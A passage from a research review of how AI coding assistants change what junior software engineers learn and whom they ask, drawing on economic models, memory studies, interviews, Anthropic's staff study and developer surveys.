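The argument also fits general engineering skill better than knowledge of one codebase. An engineer who understands the payment job cannot sell that understanding to a rival, so the firm has its own reasons to pay for it. Even if the model is right about whether firms will hire juniors, we can infer little from it about what those already hired will learn from an assistant.

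### Who learns from whom

Juniors could also keep their jobs but have weaker teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people as novices who later become experts. Each expert's project has N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and N − I novices do the rest. A novice who works beside an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill, so the more novices the best experts take on, the faster their methods spread. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ each generation, where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the others.

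Ide illustrates the effect of automation with a numerical example (N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5). Each expert has 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% a generation. If machines then take over another 0.5 of a task, each expert needs only 1.2 novices and growth falls to about 10%. Output jumps by 68% at first, partly because machines are better at the task. It also rises because the novices whom top experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now start their own projects. But those novices learn less from the weaker experts and later become weaker mentors themselves. After three generations, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines, even though every novice had a job throughout.

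The result reverses if automation saves experts so much supervision that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, or if new technology creates work that only novices can do. Ide doubts that AI has met the first condition, mainly because studies have found weaker hiring of juniors in occupations exposed to AI, but acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence about which mentors juniors end up with. Research on engineers who sit near experienced colleagues supports the premise that such proximity matters.

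Ide assumes in the main model that nobody learns from a machine. This is reasonable for a machine that fills in spreadsheets, but an AI assistant can explain the code it has found. The model therefore applies best to tacit knowledge, such as where an experienced engineer looks first when payments fail, and least well to facts anyone can get from the code.

### What happens to shared knowledge

People who work out an answer sometimes leave it where others can find it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits mostly from getting their own system working again. A clear public write-up would help many others but bring the engineer little extra benefit.

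They distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from knowledge of one person's particular situation. A good decision needs both, and the same effort produces both. Shared knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because it helps people make sense of what they find. AI advice about one's own situation makes effort less worthwhile, because it supplies what the effort was for. If X is the stock of shared knowledge, E the community's total effort and λ the amount of knowledge each unit of effort adds, then next period's stock X′ follows from

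1/X′ = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

Here Σ² is the rate at which the world changes and old knowledge loses its value. With X = 1, λE = 1 and Σ² = 0.5, X′ is also 1, so the stock of shared knowledge stays level. If AI halves effort, the stock falls to 0.86. Effort is less useful when there is less shared knowledge, so people put in even less, and the stock falls again.

Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure with an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% drop in the return to effort reduces effort by 10%, while at 4 the same drop reduces it by about a third. Below the critical value of 4, more accurate AI reduces the stock of knowledge but never eliminates it. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses it all, and once AI is accurate enough, every community does. Better ways of pooling what people discover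 always help, and they let a community use more accurate AI without losing all its knowledge.

The prediction of collapse depends on this elasticity, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured it. The critique also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension, where AI-generated data keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero even if people make no effort.

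Applying the model to one software team is a stretch, but parts of it fit well. The team's shared understanding of how payments work corresponds to general knowledge and loses value as the code changes. An assistant can rebuild much of that understanding from the code, but it cannot recover the reason for three retries, so here the assumption that AI adds nothing is close to the truth. If a new hire asks the colleague and writes the reason beside the setting, this adds to the team's knowledge for everyone, including later users of the assistant. Accepting a plausible guess instead either adds nothing to that knowledge or introduces an error.

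### Practice and decay

Several recent models follow a single person's skill instead of a community's. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people move up through skill levels at a speed that depends on their effort, and slip down at a constant rate. Help from AI raises output at every skill level but reduces effort, so people spend more time at the lower levels. More help can therefore lower productivity in the long run.

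In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an assistant's reliability also both helps and hinders learning. A junior learns little from an assistant that never works, but gets little practice working without it if it never fails. An engineer who has watched an agent fix a payment job many times may be poorly prepared to fix it when the agent can't.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the role of habit. People in its model gain skill by practising and correcting errors, lose it when they delegate, and delegate more whenever assisted work seems to go better than their own. A junior who starts slightly weaker benefits more from delegating at first, so they practise less and fall further behind. Two similar new hires can therefore end up with very different skill levels. If the amount of delegation is fixed in advance, they end up at the same level, which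 suggests that a team rule about when to use the assistant might help weak starters more than advice to use it wisely. All three papers present formal models that assume skill decays without practice, and they don't show how fast this happens to engineers.

### Why effort can improve memory

Psychologists have more direct evidence that effort helps people remember. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf had some people read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the first letter of "fast" and had to produce the second word. People remembered the words they had produced better than the ones they had read. By the same logic, a new hire who guesses what happens after the third failure and then checks the code should remember it better than one who reads the AI's explanation.

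Recalling something strengthens memory of it, an effect psychologists call the retrieval or testing effect. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down all they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled more (81% against 75%), but a week later they recalled less than those who had tested themselves (42% against 56%). An experiment on AI assistants that tests people only at the end of a session could therefore favour the method that teaches less.

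Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but improve what they can do later. Spacing practice out over several days is one example. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. Tracing a function through four files may qualify, but being stuck for two days because of a missing password does not, because the engineer learns nothing about the code.

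Assistants remove difficulties of both kinds. They make cognitive offloading easy, which means handing a tool mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. Offloading is often sensible, as with a shopping list or a calculator, but whether it is sensible for a junior engineer depends on which work they hand over. An agent that finds the file where the retry limit is set saves the junior a search, but if it also works out what a higher limit would do to refunds, the junior misses the reasoning they most need to practise.

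### Why explanations may help learning

There are good reasons to think that people learn more when they struggle less. Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, limits beginners in particular. Someone who is searching for a function, decoding unfamiliar syntax and trying to remember the original question may have no attention left for how the parts fit together. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper compared students who studied solved problems with students who solved the problems themselves. Those who studied solved problems needed less time and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

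Offloading can also have benefits. Storm and Stone, in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), found that people who saved one file on a computer before studying another remembered the second one better, apparently because they stopped trying to remember the first. An engineer who lets an assistant keep track of file names might likewise learn more about the design.

These findings can be partly reconciled with the benefits of effort. Later work on worked examples found that full explanations help beginners but become useless or even harmful as learners gain knowledge, because learners then have to process material they no longer need. Memory experiments mostly use words and passages that participants already understand, which leaves them attention to spare, but a codebase is far more complicated. Explanations might therefore help new hires in their first weeks but hold them back a few months later.

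This argument holds only if engineers use the freed attention to understand the answer. Students given a worked example in an experiment have nothing to do but study it, whereas a junior engineer with a working fix has another task waiting and may move on without learning why the fix works.

### Programming as building a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than the program itself. This suggests that a newcomer should be learning that theory. Someone who has a theory in this sense, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it (*Programming as Theory Building: A Summary*).

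For the payment job, this would include knowing that a failed charge cancels an order, why the team preferred cancelling to waiting, and which changes would fit the design. It closely resembles what researchers in this field test as code comprehension, but with more emphasis on judging changes nobody has made yet. Naur described a new team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The new team had the full code, good documentation and advice from the original team. It still proposed changes that ignored what the design could already do, and the original team saw the problem at once.

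Naur concluded that newcomers need to work closely with people who already have the theory. He also thought that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, but he wrote that its death becomes visible when requests for changes "cannot be intelligently answered".

Naur's essay rests on a few cases from his own experience, and agents have weakened part of its argument. He doubted that anyone could rebuild a theory of a program from text alone, but agents now answer many questions about systems that way. On Naur's view, though, even a perfect answer does not give the reader a theory. A new hire builds one by predicting what the system will do, being wrong and finding out why.

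### What the data could show

The ideas conflict most clearly over a junior engineer who learns a piece of code with an AI assistant and later has to work on it without one. The research on effort suggests that this engineer will do worse than one who learned without help, while the research on worked examples suggests that a beginner may do better. Measuring how well engineers perform while using the assistant can't settle the question, because both bodies of research allow for improvement during use.

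| Idea | What the data should show if it holds |
|---|---|
| Rule for asking | Juniors ask more questions in total. How-to and system questions move to assistants, while why questions mostly stay with people. |
| Passing problems up | Juniors who ask only for answers know less of the system. Those who ask for explanations may know more. |
| Ide's model of mentors | Juniors work less with the best senior engineers, even where hiring holds up. |
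| Shared knowledge | People publish fewer answers and write down fewer of their discoveries. |
| Habit and decay | Small early differences in skill or reliance grow over time. |
| Generation and retrieval | Assisted learners do worse on a later test without the assistant, and the gap widens with delay. |
| Worked examples | Beginners who study explanations do at least as well on that test. The advantage shrinks with experience. |
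| Naur's theory building | Assisted newcomers can describe what code does but are worse at judging a change to it. |

A controlled experiment lasting a few hours can test the predictions about memory, especially if participants return a week later, but testing Ide's would require records of who worked with whom over many years.

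## Interviews with junior and senior engineers

If the rule for asking holds, engineers should take how-to and system questions to AI assistants and mostly keep asking people "why" questions. Several groups of researchers have interviewed engineers about where they now take their questions and how the change has affected their learning.

### Which questions still reach senior colleagues

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian companies, mostly in the Pernambuco region. They recruited participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn. The participants had held their jobs for four months to two years, and all but two were men. Bastos conducted nine of the video interviews, and a second interviewer with a related research topic conducted the other four.

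Bastos labelled each interview passage by topic and grouped the labels into themes. The labels came from the first nine interviews, and Bastos added none for the other four. This is only modest evidence that the list was complete, because one researcher did the analysis, and someone who already has a list tends to find passages that fit it.

In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking seniors about syntax, library choices and implementation because AI answered those questions. They still asked seniors about the project's conventions, architecture and business rules, which are the company's requirements for what the software must do. One junior used to ask how to implement something, but now asked whether the finished code followed the company's rules. The new hire with the payment job would no longer ask a colleague how to write a retry loop, but might still ask whether five retries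 are acceptable.

The exception was a developer at an IT consultancy, who still took the same kinds of question to seniors. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that the change depends on how far people have made AI part of their routine. That doesn't explain this case well, since the developer said he would usually rather ask AI than a person. Another participant, an intern, did not use AI at work. If the developer was the only exception, the intern is one of the 12 whose questions to seniors changed, and the reason must be something other than using AI.

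The 13 interviewees were people whom the researchers could reach and who agreed to talk, so the interviews cannot show how common the change is. Even in a random sample, a result of 12 out of 13 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. The interviews are more useful for showing how habits change, including which questions juniors stop asking colleagues and why.

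Juniors in the United States described a similar division when Feng and colleagues interviewed ten of them in the summer of 2025. One asked AI where to find something in a file or what a function did. Another asked people why something was done, because an AI model could not know a reason that existed only in someone's head. A third said an assistant trained on the company's sparse documentation sometimes gave misleading answers, though it was good at linking to its sources.

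Some seniors encouraged juniors to ask AI instead of colleagues. One junior's mentor said that any further questions could go to ChatGPT, and the junior concluded that the mentor trusted it to teach "the same way that he would teach me". Another junior's former mentor had hinted that the internet had an answer for everything, which the junior took as a complaint about asking too much. AI assistants therefore give busy colleagues a polite way to turn questions away.

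Juniors and seniors disagreed about the quality of the questions that juniors still ask colleagues. A Brazilian intern said that AI helped him come with a more precise question that explained what had failed and why. But a senior whom Feng and colleagues interviewed regularly got messages from juniors saying that something did not work, with no theory about the cause. The two worked at different companies and each described only one side of the exchange, so both may be right.

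Simple questions also used to show mentors what a newcomer had not understood. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to check basic understanding themselves.

Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity*, interviewed 13 professionals, including two interns, at four companies and also found people consulting AI before colleagues. One intern was glad to save experienced colleagues' time. The two Brazilian studies share an author and a city, Recife, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated teams would be.

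However, *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 software professionals, found that people who made more use of AI in a discerning way also reported more knowledge-sharing with teammates. Both findings can be true, because someone may ask colleagues less than they did two years ago and still ask more than a teammate who rarely uses AI. The survey was not limited to juniors, and its result may arise because sociable engineers are more willing to try new tools.

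### Using AI where the answer can be checked

The Brazilian juniors said they used AI when they could check the result and otherwise avoided it. Being able to check mattered more to them than the deadline or the difficulty of the task. Bastos and Ribeiro call this verification-conditioned use. One engineer at a large technology company said she used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because she could not judge the result if she didn't.

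The rule for asking helps explain why this is sensible. In the earlier example, asking an assistant why the job makes three attempts had an expected value of −332 minutes, because its answer had a 30% chance of being right and a wrong one would waste 600 minutes. Suppose the new hire could spend ten minutes on a check that exposed any wrong answer. The loss from a wrong answer would then fall to zero, and the expected value would be 0.3 × 300 − 2 − 10 = 78 minutes. An unreliable assistant can be worth asking if its mistakes are easy to catch. But the only sure way to check the reason for three attempts is to ask the colleague who chose that number.

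Participants gave AI tasks such as page layouts, simple database operations, automated tests and explanations of existing code. They kept architecture, business rules, infrastructure settings and work that spanned several repositories for themselves. If they strictly followed the rule of giving AI only work they could check, the newest engineers would use it least, since they can check the least.

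Two participants described using AI for work they did not fully understand. A developer at a financial technology company let AI implement a business rule that he had not mastered. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse operations. An intern used AI to connect a product to Google Maps without knowing the subject. The intern asked a colleague to review the code but still felt uneasy about it.

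Bastos and Ribeiro treat these cases as examples of what happens when people ignore the rule, but other parts of the interviews also fit the rule poorly. Participants said that AI let them finish tasks in languages they had not mastered and use libraries they had never tried. They may have checked that the program ran but not that they understood it. Running the code would show that a map appears on the page, but a quick test of the payment job might not show that a higher retry limit also affects refunds. The rule is probably better evidence of what juniors consider good practice than of what they do every day.

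Juniors do not always choose how much they use AI. Three of the 13 juniors had deadlines that assumed they would use it. Of the 20 engineers Feng and colleagues surveyed, 16 said their companies actively encouraged AI use.

### Ten juniors and three bugs

Feng and colleagues also recorded what juniors did with an agent. They first asked five senior engineers to describe work that calls for experience, break it into steps and rank the resulting tasks. They turned the highest-ranked task into a debugging exercise for ten juniors, then had five other seniors review the juniors' work.

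The exercise was an administration website that froze without an error message. It had three bugs: a background script mishandled certain web addresses, one page redrew itself endlessly, and faulty navigation code loaded pages twice. The researchers hid the browser's error messages because one of the seniors had met a similar bug that gave no warning. The juniors had 30 minutes and used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They could let the agent edit the code or use it only to search the code and answer questions.

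Five juniors fixed all three bugs, in 13 to 26 minutes. Three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none. The junior who fixed none was unfamiliar with JavaScript, the website's programming language. This junior asked mostly about concepts and later regretted not relying more on the agent.

When the juniors used the agent only for questions, 12 of their 27 prompts were about what a piece of code did, 10 were about the bugs, and only three were about general concepts. When they let the agent edit, most prompts were about the bugs. The juniors had no one available who had written the code, so the exercise can't show which questions they would have taken to a colleague.

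The juniors could fix the bugs without understanding much about the website. Afterwards, half of them rated their understanding of its code at 2 out of 5, and none gave a 5. One who had fixed two bugs in seven minutes said that Cursor had done the work, and that they usually "go to Instagram" while an agent is running. Another fixed all three bugs, then asked the agent how the fixes worked and took notes. A manager who saw only the repaired website could not have told which of these two had tried to learn from the task.

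These juniors also said they were careful with AI in code they knew. One would not use it for anything they could not do themselves. In unfamiliar code, however, several relied on the agent more, even though they were less able to check its work. One trusted Cursor more than themselves until they had learned the codebase. The setting probably contributed, because they had half an hour to work on a stranger's code and their mistakes could not harm customers. Several said they would have used AI less with more time.

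The juniors' average confidence in their ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 during the exercise (effect size 0.71). Feng and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without AI, so the drop might have come from the difficulty of the three bugs rather than from using AI.

The five senior reviewers each looked at the work of two juniors, spending 12 minutes on each. They saw the code, the prompts, a written account of the bugs, and which of the agent's changes the junior had accepted. One senior inferred that a junior felt overwhelmed because the junior had asked what a function did. Another saw a "prompting spiral" in the work of a junior who kept asking for fixes without reading them and fixed only one bug. A third thought that a junior's narrow technical prompts had often led the junior in the wrong direction, though this junior fixed all three bugs. The seniors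 saw anonymous records and could not ask the juniors whether these impressions were right.

Three seniors wanted the juniors to combine AI with ordinary tools, such as text search and logs of program activity. Some thought prompt histories could show seniors how a junior thinks when they cannot work side by side. Feng and colleagues propose that teams review a few important prompts along with the code. But one senior compared this to questioning someone's use of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and pointed out that a history does not show whether the junior read the answers or just kept pressing "accept".

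### Greater autonomy and shallower learning

Most of the juniors Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed said AI made them more autonomous. An intern who worked on cloud systems felt capable of anything with it, then added, "But without it, no." A developer at an online retailer felt less autonomous because of AI, and expected never to program as well as people who had trained without it.

Most also thought they learned less deeply. The retail developer found what he learned from AI "much more forgettable" than what he would have learned by making a mistake and searching for the cause. Another participant thought that the faster an answer came, the less the mind needed to store it. These accounts agree with the research on effort and memory, but the participants have little basis for comparing learning with and without AI. One of the American juniors told Feng and colleagues that AI had been available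 for their whole career, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Other juniors described AI as a good teacher. One had replaced introductory video courses with small AI-written examples to experiment with, and another used AI to learn the finance their job required. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Work Systems* (Balasuriya, Hjalmarsson Jordanius and Juell-Skielse, 2026), a study of 35 developers, likewise found that juniors experienced AI-assisted learning as well as higher productivity.

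People often report gains and losses together. In a survey of practitioners for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% reported significant learning benefits from AI and another 32% reported some. Yet 64% also named skill degradation as a problem, so nearly everyone who named it must also have reported some learning benefit. The researchers caution that these answers do not establish that anyone's ability changed. A junior could well learn a new library faster with AI while getting worse at tracing code by hand, and a general question about learning would not distinguish the two.

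Several of the Brazilian juniors had rules to protect their learning. They reviewed all the AI's output, refused to use functions they did not understand, asked for explanations or practised on exercises without AI. These rules did not depend on experience, since an intern four months into the job and an engineer with a year's experience both insisted on understanding the code they used. *Managing AI dependency* (Harlan, Ly and Tsai, 2026), a study for Google's DORA research programme, found similar habits among students at the University of California, Berkeley. Some tried problems alone before turning to AI, and one avoided paying for AI tools for fear of overusing them. Neither study checked how often people kept to these rules under a deadline.

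### Seeing dependence in others

Bastos and Ribeiro asked participants whether AI creates dependence. Nearly all said it does, but nearly all also said they had not become dependent themselves. One developer described colleagues as "hostage to a prompt" but said he used AI for explanations and learning. Only two admitted to the problem. The retail developer was afraid of feeling lost in complex situations, and the cloud intern said it would be very hard to give up Claude and use only GPT.

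Embarrassment may explain some of the denials. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but respondents estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should be close, since the respondents and their peers belong to the same population. In a second survey, students who were asked to explain the gap mentioned shame and worries about seeming incompetent. This research was about use, not dependence, and students may also overestimate how much others use AI.

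If working engineers feel the same way, asking AI instead of a colleague still carries a risk to a junior's reputation. The junior avoids looking ignorant in front of a colleague, but may worry about seeming unable to work without AI. The Brazilian intern who did not use AI at work explained that people can recognise its writing. One of the American juniors had felt like a fraud after using Cursor at a hackathon.

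People who call themselves dependent on AI mean different things by it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent still disagreed, on average, with the statements researchers use to measure dependence, such as being unable to bear losing access. They described dependence as using AI constantly, using it to save effort and letting it do their thinking. One programmer in the group had noticed their coding skills declining as they wrote less code and reviewed more.

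People can also feel dependent for other reasons. Harlan and colleagues point out that students now attempt harder problems than they would have without AI, which could make them uneasy even if their skills were intact. Interviews can therefore show that people feel dependent, but not whether they would have done better without the assistant.

### Whether juniors lose the practice they need

Bastos and Ribeiro draw on their findings to argue that there is a "formative paradox". Employers increasingly value engineers who can judge code, because AI can write it. Engineers have traditionally developed that judgment by writing code, getting it wrong and finding out why. If AI writes the code, juniors lose that practice just when they most need the judgment it develops.

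The claim about employers comes from the juniors' own impressions of the job market, while the claim about practice has support from senior engineers. One told Feng and colleagues that engineers have to take down a live database to learn not to do it. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, heard similar views when they interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work in South Korea. One of the seniors said that knowing how work should not be done makes someone senior. One of the students had seen only good examples and did not know what bad ones looked like.

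Another Korean student had earned the same grade in two related courses, one with assignments that AI could do and one without. The student felt that the second had taught them much more, while the first had mainly improved their use of GPT. The comparison is less controlled than Yu and Moon suggest when they call the conditions nearly controlled, because the courses covered different material and the only measure of learning was the student's own impression.

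The seniors' memories have a similar weakness. They learned from failure partly because they had no assistant, so they cannot say whether they would have learned as much in another way. The interviews also leave out people who quit the profession because of the same struggles. Some seniors thought that juniors could build judgment by other means. One said that reading a lot of other people's code gave them a mental map of how systems connect. A junior could also read AI-written code for this purpose. Another expected AI to help juniors "create messes faster" and learn from them. While using AI, the developer whose client found the faulty business rule made the kind of mistake that seniors describe as formative.

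How much practice juniors lose also depends on how they use the assistant. Those who use it only where they can check the result still do unfamiliar work by hand, so they keep much of the practice, though Bastos and Ribeiro note that this makes them slower. The argument applies most strongly to juniors who hand over work they cannot yet judge, as several did in the debugging exercise. Tight deadlines encourage this, and other people's behaviour can too. One Korean student wanted to do assignments alone but gave up when classmates using GPT got nearly perfect scores.

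Employers can also affect the outcome. Most of the seniors Yu and Moon interviewed said they now used AI for simple tasks they would once have given to juniors. Juniors then get no practice from those tasks, whether or not they use AI themselves. But a senior at a large electronics company said juniors there did and learned much the same things as before, only now with AI. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training at large companies protects juniors' work, since a startup founder they interviewed had dismissed many juniors and seen no effect on productivity. They offer this as a tentative hypothesis because it rests on a contrast between two companies.

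## Workplace and forum data on where questions now go

Interviews with a few dozen engineers can show why people take questions to AI assistants, but not how common the habit is. Companies, survey firms and public forums have data on thousands of developers. Most of these data combine all experience levels, so they describe the profession as a whole better than they describe juniors.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

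In August 2025 Anthropic studied how its engineers and researchers used its AI model, Claude. It surveyed 132 of them, interviewed 53 and analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code, second only to the 55% who used it daily for debugging. Uses varied by team, and understanding code was the main purpose of 49% of the security team's Claude Code sessions.

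Many staff also now asked Claude first when they had a question they would once have taken to a colleague. One employee asked "way more questions" than before and took 80–90% of them to Claude. Whether colleagues got fewer questions from this employee depends on how much the total grew. If the employee used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 30 in total, sending 85% to Claude leaves four or five for colleagues, but if the total is now 100, it leaves 15. Some increase is expected under the rule for asking, because many small questions are worth two minutes of an assistant's time but not a colleague's.

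Another employee estimated that Claude had reduced their dependence on the team by 80%, but they still talked to people about the "crucial" remaining 20%, which was mostly questions that depended on context or strategy. An engineer said they had a lot of information about their team's code that Claude did not have by default, and that doing a task themselves was sometimes quicker than explaining it all.

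About half of the staff said collaboration in their team had not changed. Others said they worked more with Claude than with any colleague. Some were glad not to take up colleagues' time, while one disliked how often people answered questions with "have you asked Claude?" Several said Claude could now do much of the coaching that senior engineers used to do. One senior engineer was sad that juniors asked them fewer questions, but thought the juniors "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster".

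The senior engineer may be right but can't easily tell. Juniors who use Claude will finish work sooner whether or not they understand it, and a senior who hears fewer questions has less evidence of what the juniors understand.

Anthropic surveyed its own staff about its own product, and the first item in the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for the respondent's name. About half of the responses came from posts in internal chat channels and the rest from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond, so enthusiasts and people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented, as the company acknowledges. Praise for Claude is therefore weaker evidence than complaints, which staff had less reason to exaggerate.

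The questionnaire has no questions about colleagues or mentoring, so all the study's evidence that questions are moving from people to Claude comes from the interviews. The 80–90% figure is one person's estimate. The questionnaire includes a question about experience, with "less than 3 years" as the lowest band, but Anthropic published no separate results for that group.

### What debugging used to teach

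Some staff worried about losing "incidental" or "collateral" learning, their terms for what a person picks up while looking for something else. One explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help solve it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude takes them straight to the fault, so they do much less of this reading.

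The new hire with the payment job might have to find out why one customer's charge failed. Searching by hand, they might open the refund code, the email templates and an old script that imports bank holidays before finding a space in the card number. The one-line fix requires none of that other reading, but the reading would help if a refund failed on a bank holiday three months later. An agent would have found the space in a minute, but the new hire would have learned nothing else about the system.

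Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask AI. A third thought that people could miss the chance to learn a task on an easy version and then struggle with a harder one. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", because checking Claude's work takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it.

Wandering through a codebase is also an inefficient way to learn it. An engineer who saves two hours of debugging could learn more by spending one of them studying the payment system's design. Anthropic could not tell how its staff used the time they saved, but they estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, so some of the saved time probably went into extra tasks. One employee said that testing ideas more quickly had sped up their learning. Another occasionally solved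 a problem without Claude to stay sharp. A senior engineer who had learned "the hard way" thought that a junior would need deliberate effort to keep improving. None of them could know how much they would have learned by working differently, though Anthropic has since run a randomized trial with developers learning a new library.

The transcripts suggest that staff were also handing over larger pieces of work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in each session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions for building new features rose from 14% to 37%. In Garicano's terms, this is a move from AI that people consult towards AI that works alone. But these are shares and averages, so the total number of questions people asked Claude about the code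 may still have risen.

### Asking Claude before the author

By June 2026 the team that builds Claude Code had made asking Claude a norm. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), director of engineering Fiona Fung explains that engineers used to start by finding whoever wrote the code. Claude now helps with every change, so knowing who made one is no longer enough. Engineers on the team first work out what they need, such as the cause of a new fault, an expert who can answer a customer, or the background to a decision. They then ask Claude, consider whether its answer is sufficient, and look for a way to automate similar questions.

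There is a good reason for the norm besides saving time. If an agent had written the payment job and set it to retry three times, the engineer who approved the change might never have thought about the number. The new hire could overcome the fear of asking, go to the person named in the change history and still not learn why it was chosen. The team's understanding of the program, which Naur called its theory, would then lack that reason, and no colleague could supply it. A record of the engineer's instructions to the agent might help, if the team had kept one.

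The team also now plans less through design documents and more through prototypes and discussion in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before they are merged). This could make the reasons for a design easier or harder to find. An agent can search a written discussion, but if the team chose a design because a prototype felt better, there may be no written record of why.

Fung writes that newcomers become effective much faster than they did a year earlier and that engineers now ship real code within their first week. She gives no figures, and the change could have several explanations. Newcomers may understand the codebase sooner because Claude explains it to them. Claude may also have become good enough to make useful changes for people who don't understand the code, which is quite possible on a team where Fung had not seen a change made without Claude for four months.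 Or the newcomers may be more experienced, since Fung says she looks for people with strong product sense or deep knowledge of systems. Counting the days until their first change can't separate these explanations, but asking newcomers to predict, without Claude, what a change would break could help.

Fung said on a podcast that when the team worked this way, "after a while, we felt it could start being a lonely experience", as Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*. The team responded with hackathons and pair-programming lunches. Fung considered both successful and said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. People can learn things by watching that they would not have thought to ask about, and an assistant that only answers questions does not offer this. These are one manager's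 impressions of a team that works with agents all day, but she had little reason to invent a drawback of her own product.

### What developers say in surveys

Stack Overflow's annual survey of developers received 30,903 responses (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). When looking for answers, 83% of respondents searched online and 70% asked an AI agent. On a separate question about where to find specific answers, 72% chose the people they work with, 63% the code and 60% documentation.

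Colleagues therefore remain a major source of answers, even though most developers also use AI. But respondents could choose several options, and the percentages show how many people use each source, not how many questions they ask. Someone who asks an agent fifty questions a day and a colleague one a month would count once for each, so colleagues could be receiving far fewer questions than before.

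The survey also provides some support for what the Brazilian juniors described, that engineers use AI where they can check its output. When asked about trust, 48% of respondents said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Evidence on mentoring is more limited. LeadDev (2025), a publisher for engineering managers, reported that 38% of respondents to its 2025 survey agreed that AI tools had reduced the direct mentoring junior engineers get from seniors. Agreeing meant accepting both that mentoring had fallen and that AI was the reason. Respondents who blamed a decline on remote work or layoffs should have disagreed, so the share who had seen a decline could be higher than 38%. It could also be lower, because people worried about AI may have agreed without noticing any change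 in their own team. Counting mentoring sessions or messages between seniors and juniors over several years would be more reliable than asking for opinions.

Juniors and seniors also assess the results differently. In a 2026 survey by the software outsourcing company BairesDev, 85% of juniors said AI had improved their understanding of software development, but only 16% of seniors believed that juniors fully understood the AI-generated code they submitted. Okoone's *Junior developers believe AI improves learning* notes that these figures are compatible. A junior may know more about databases than a year ago and still be unable to explain a change they submitted yesterday. Full understanding is also a demanding standard, which many seniors might not meet for their own AI-generated code.

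The technology company Adaptavist surveyed 1,000 developers in the UK, the US, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands for its report *New developer realities*. In November, Woollacott (2026) reported in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* that nearly half of them thought AI was making software a less attractive career. Three in ten said it was already harming their progress, and the problems they mentioned included a lack of hands-on learning. These figures measure how developers feel about their careers, not how much practice they get.

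*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, October 2026) gives more results from what appears to be the same survey. It found that 52% of developers used AI more than necessary in order to meet their employer's expectations, and 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used AI rather than the quality of their work.

Pressure of this kind could lead juniors to ask an assistant even when a colleague would give a better answer. In the earlier example about the reason for three retries, a new hire who overrated the assistant expected to gain 208 minutes by asking it and 255 by asking the colleague. If pleasing a manager who tracks AI use were worth more to the new hire than the 47-minute difference, they would ask the assistant. Usage figures from such a company would be weak evidence of which source juniors found more helpful.

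### What colleagues lose when questions become private

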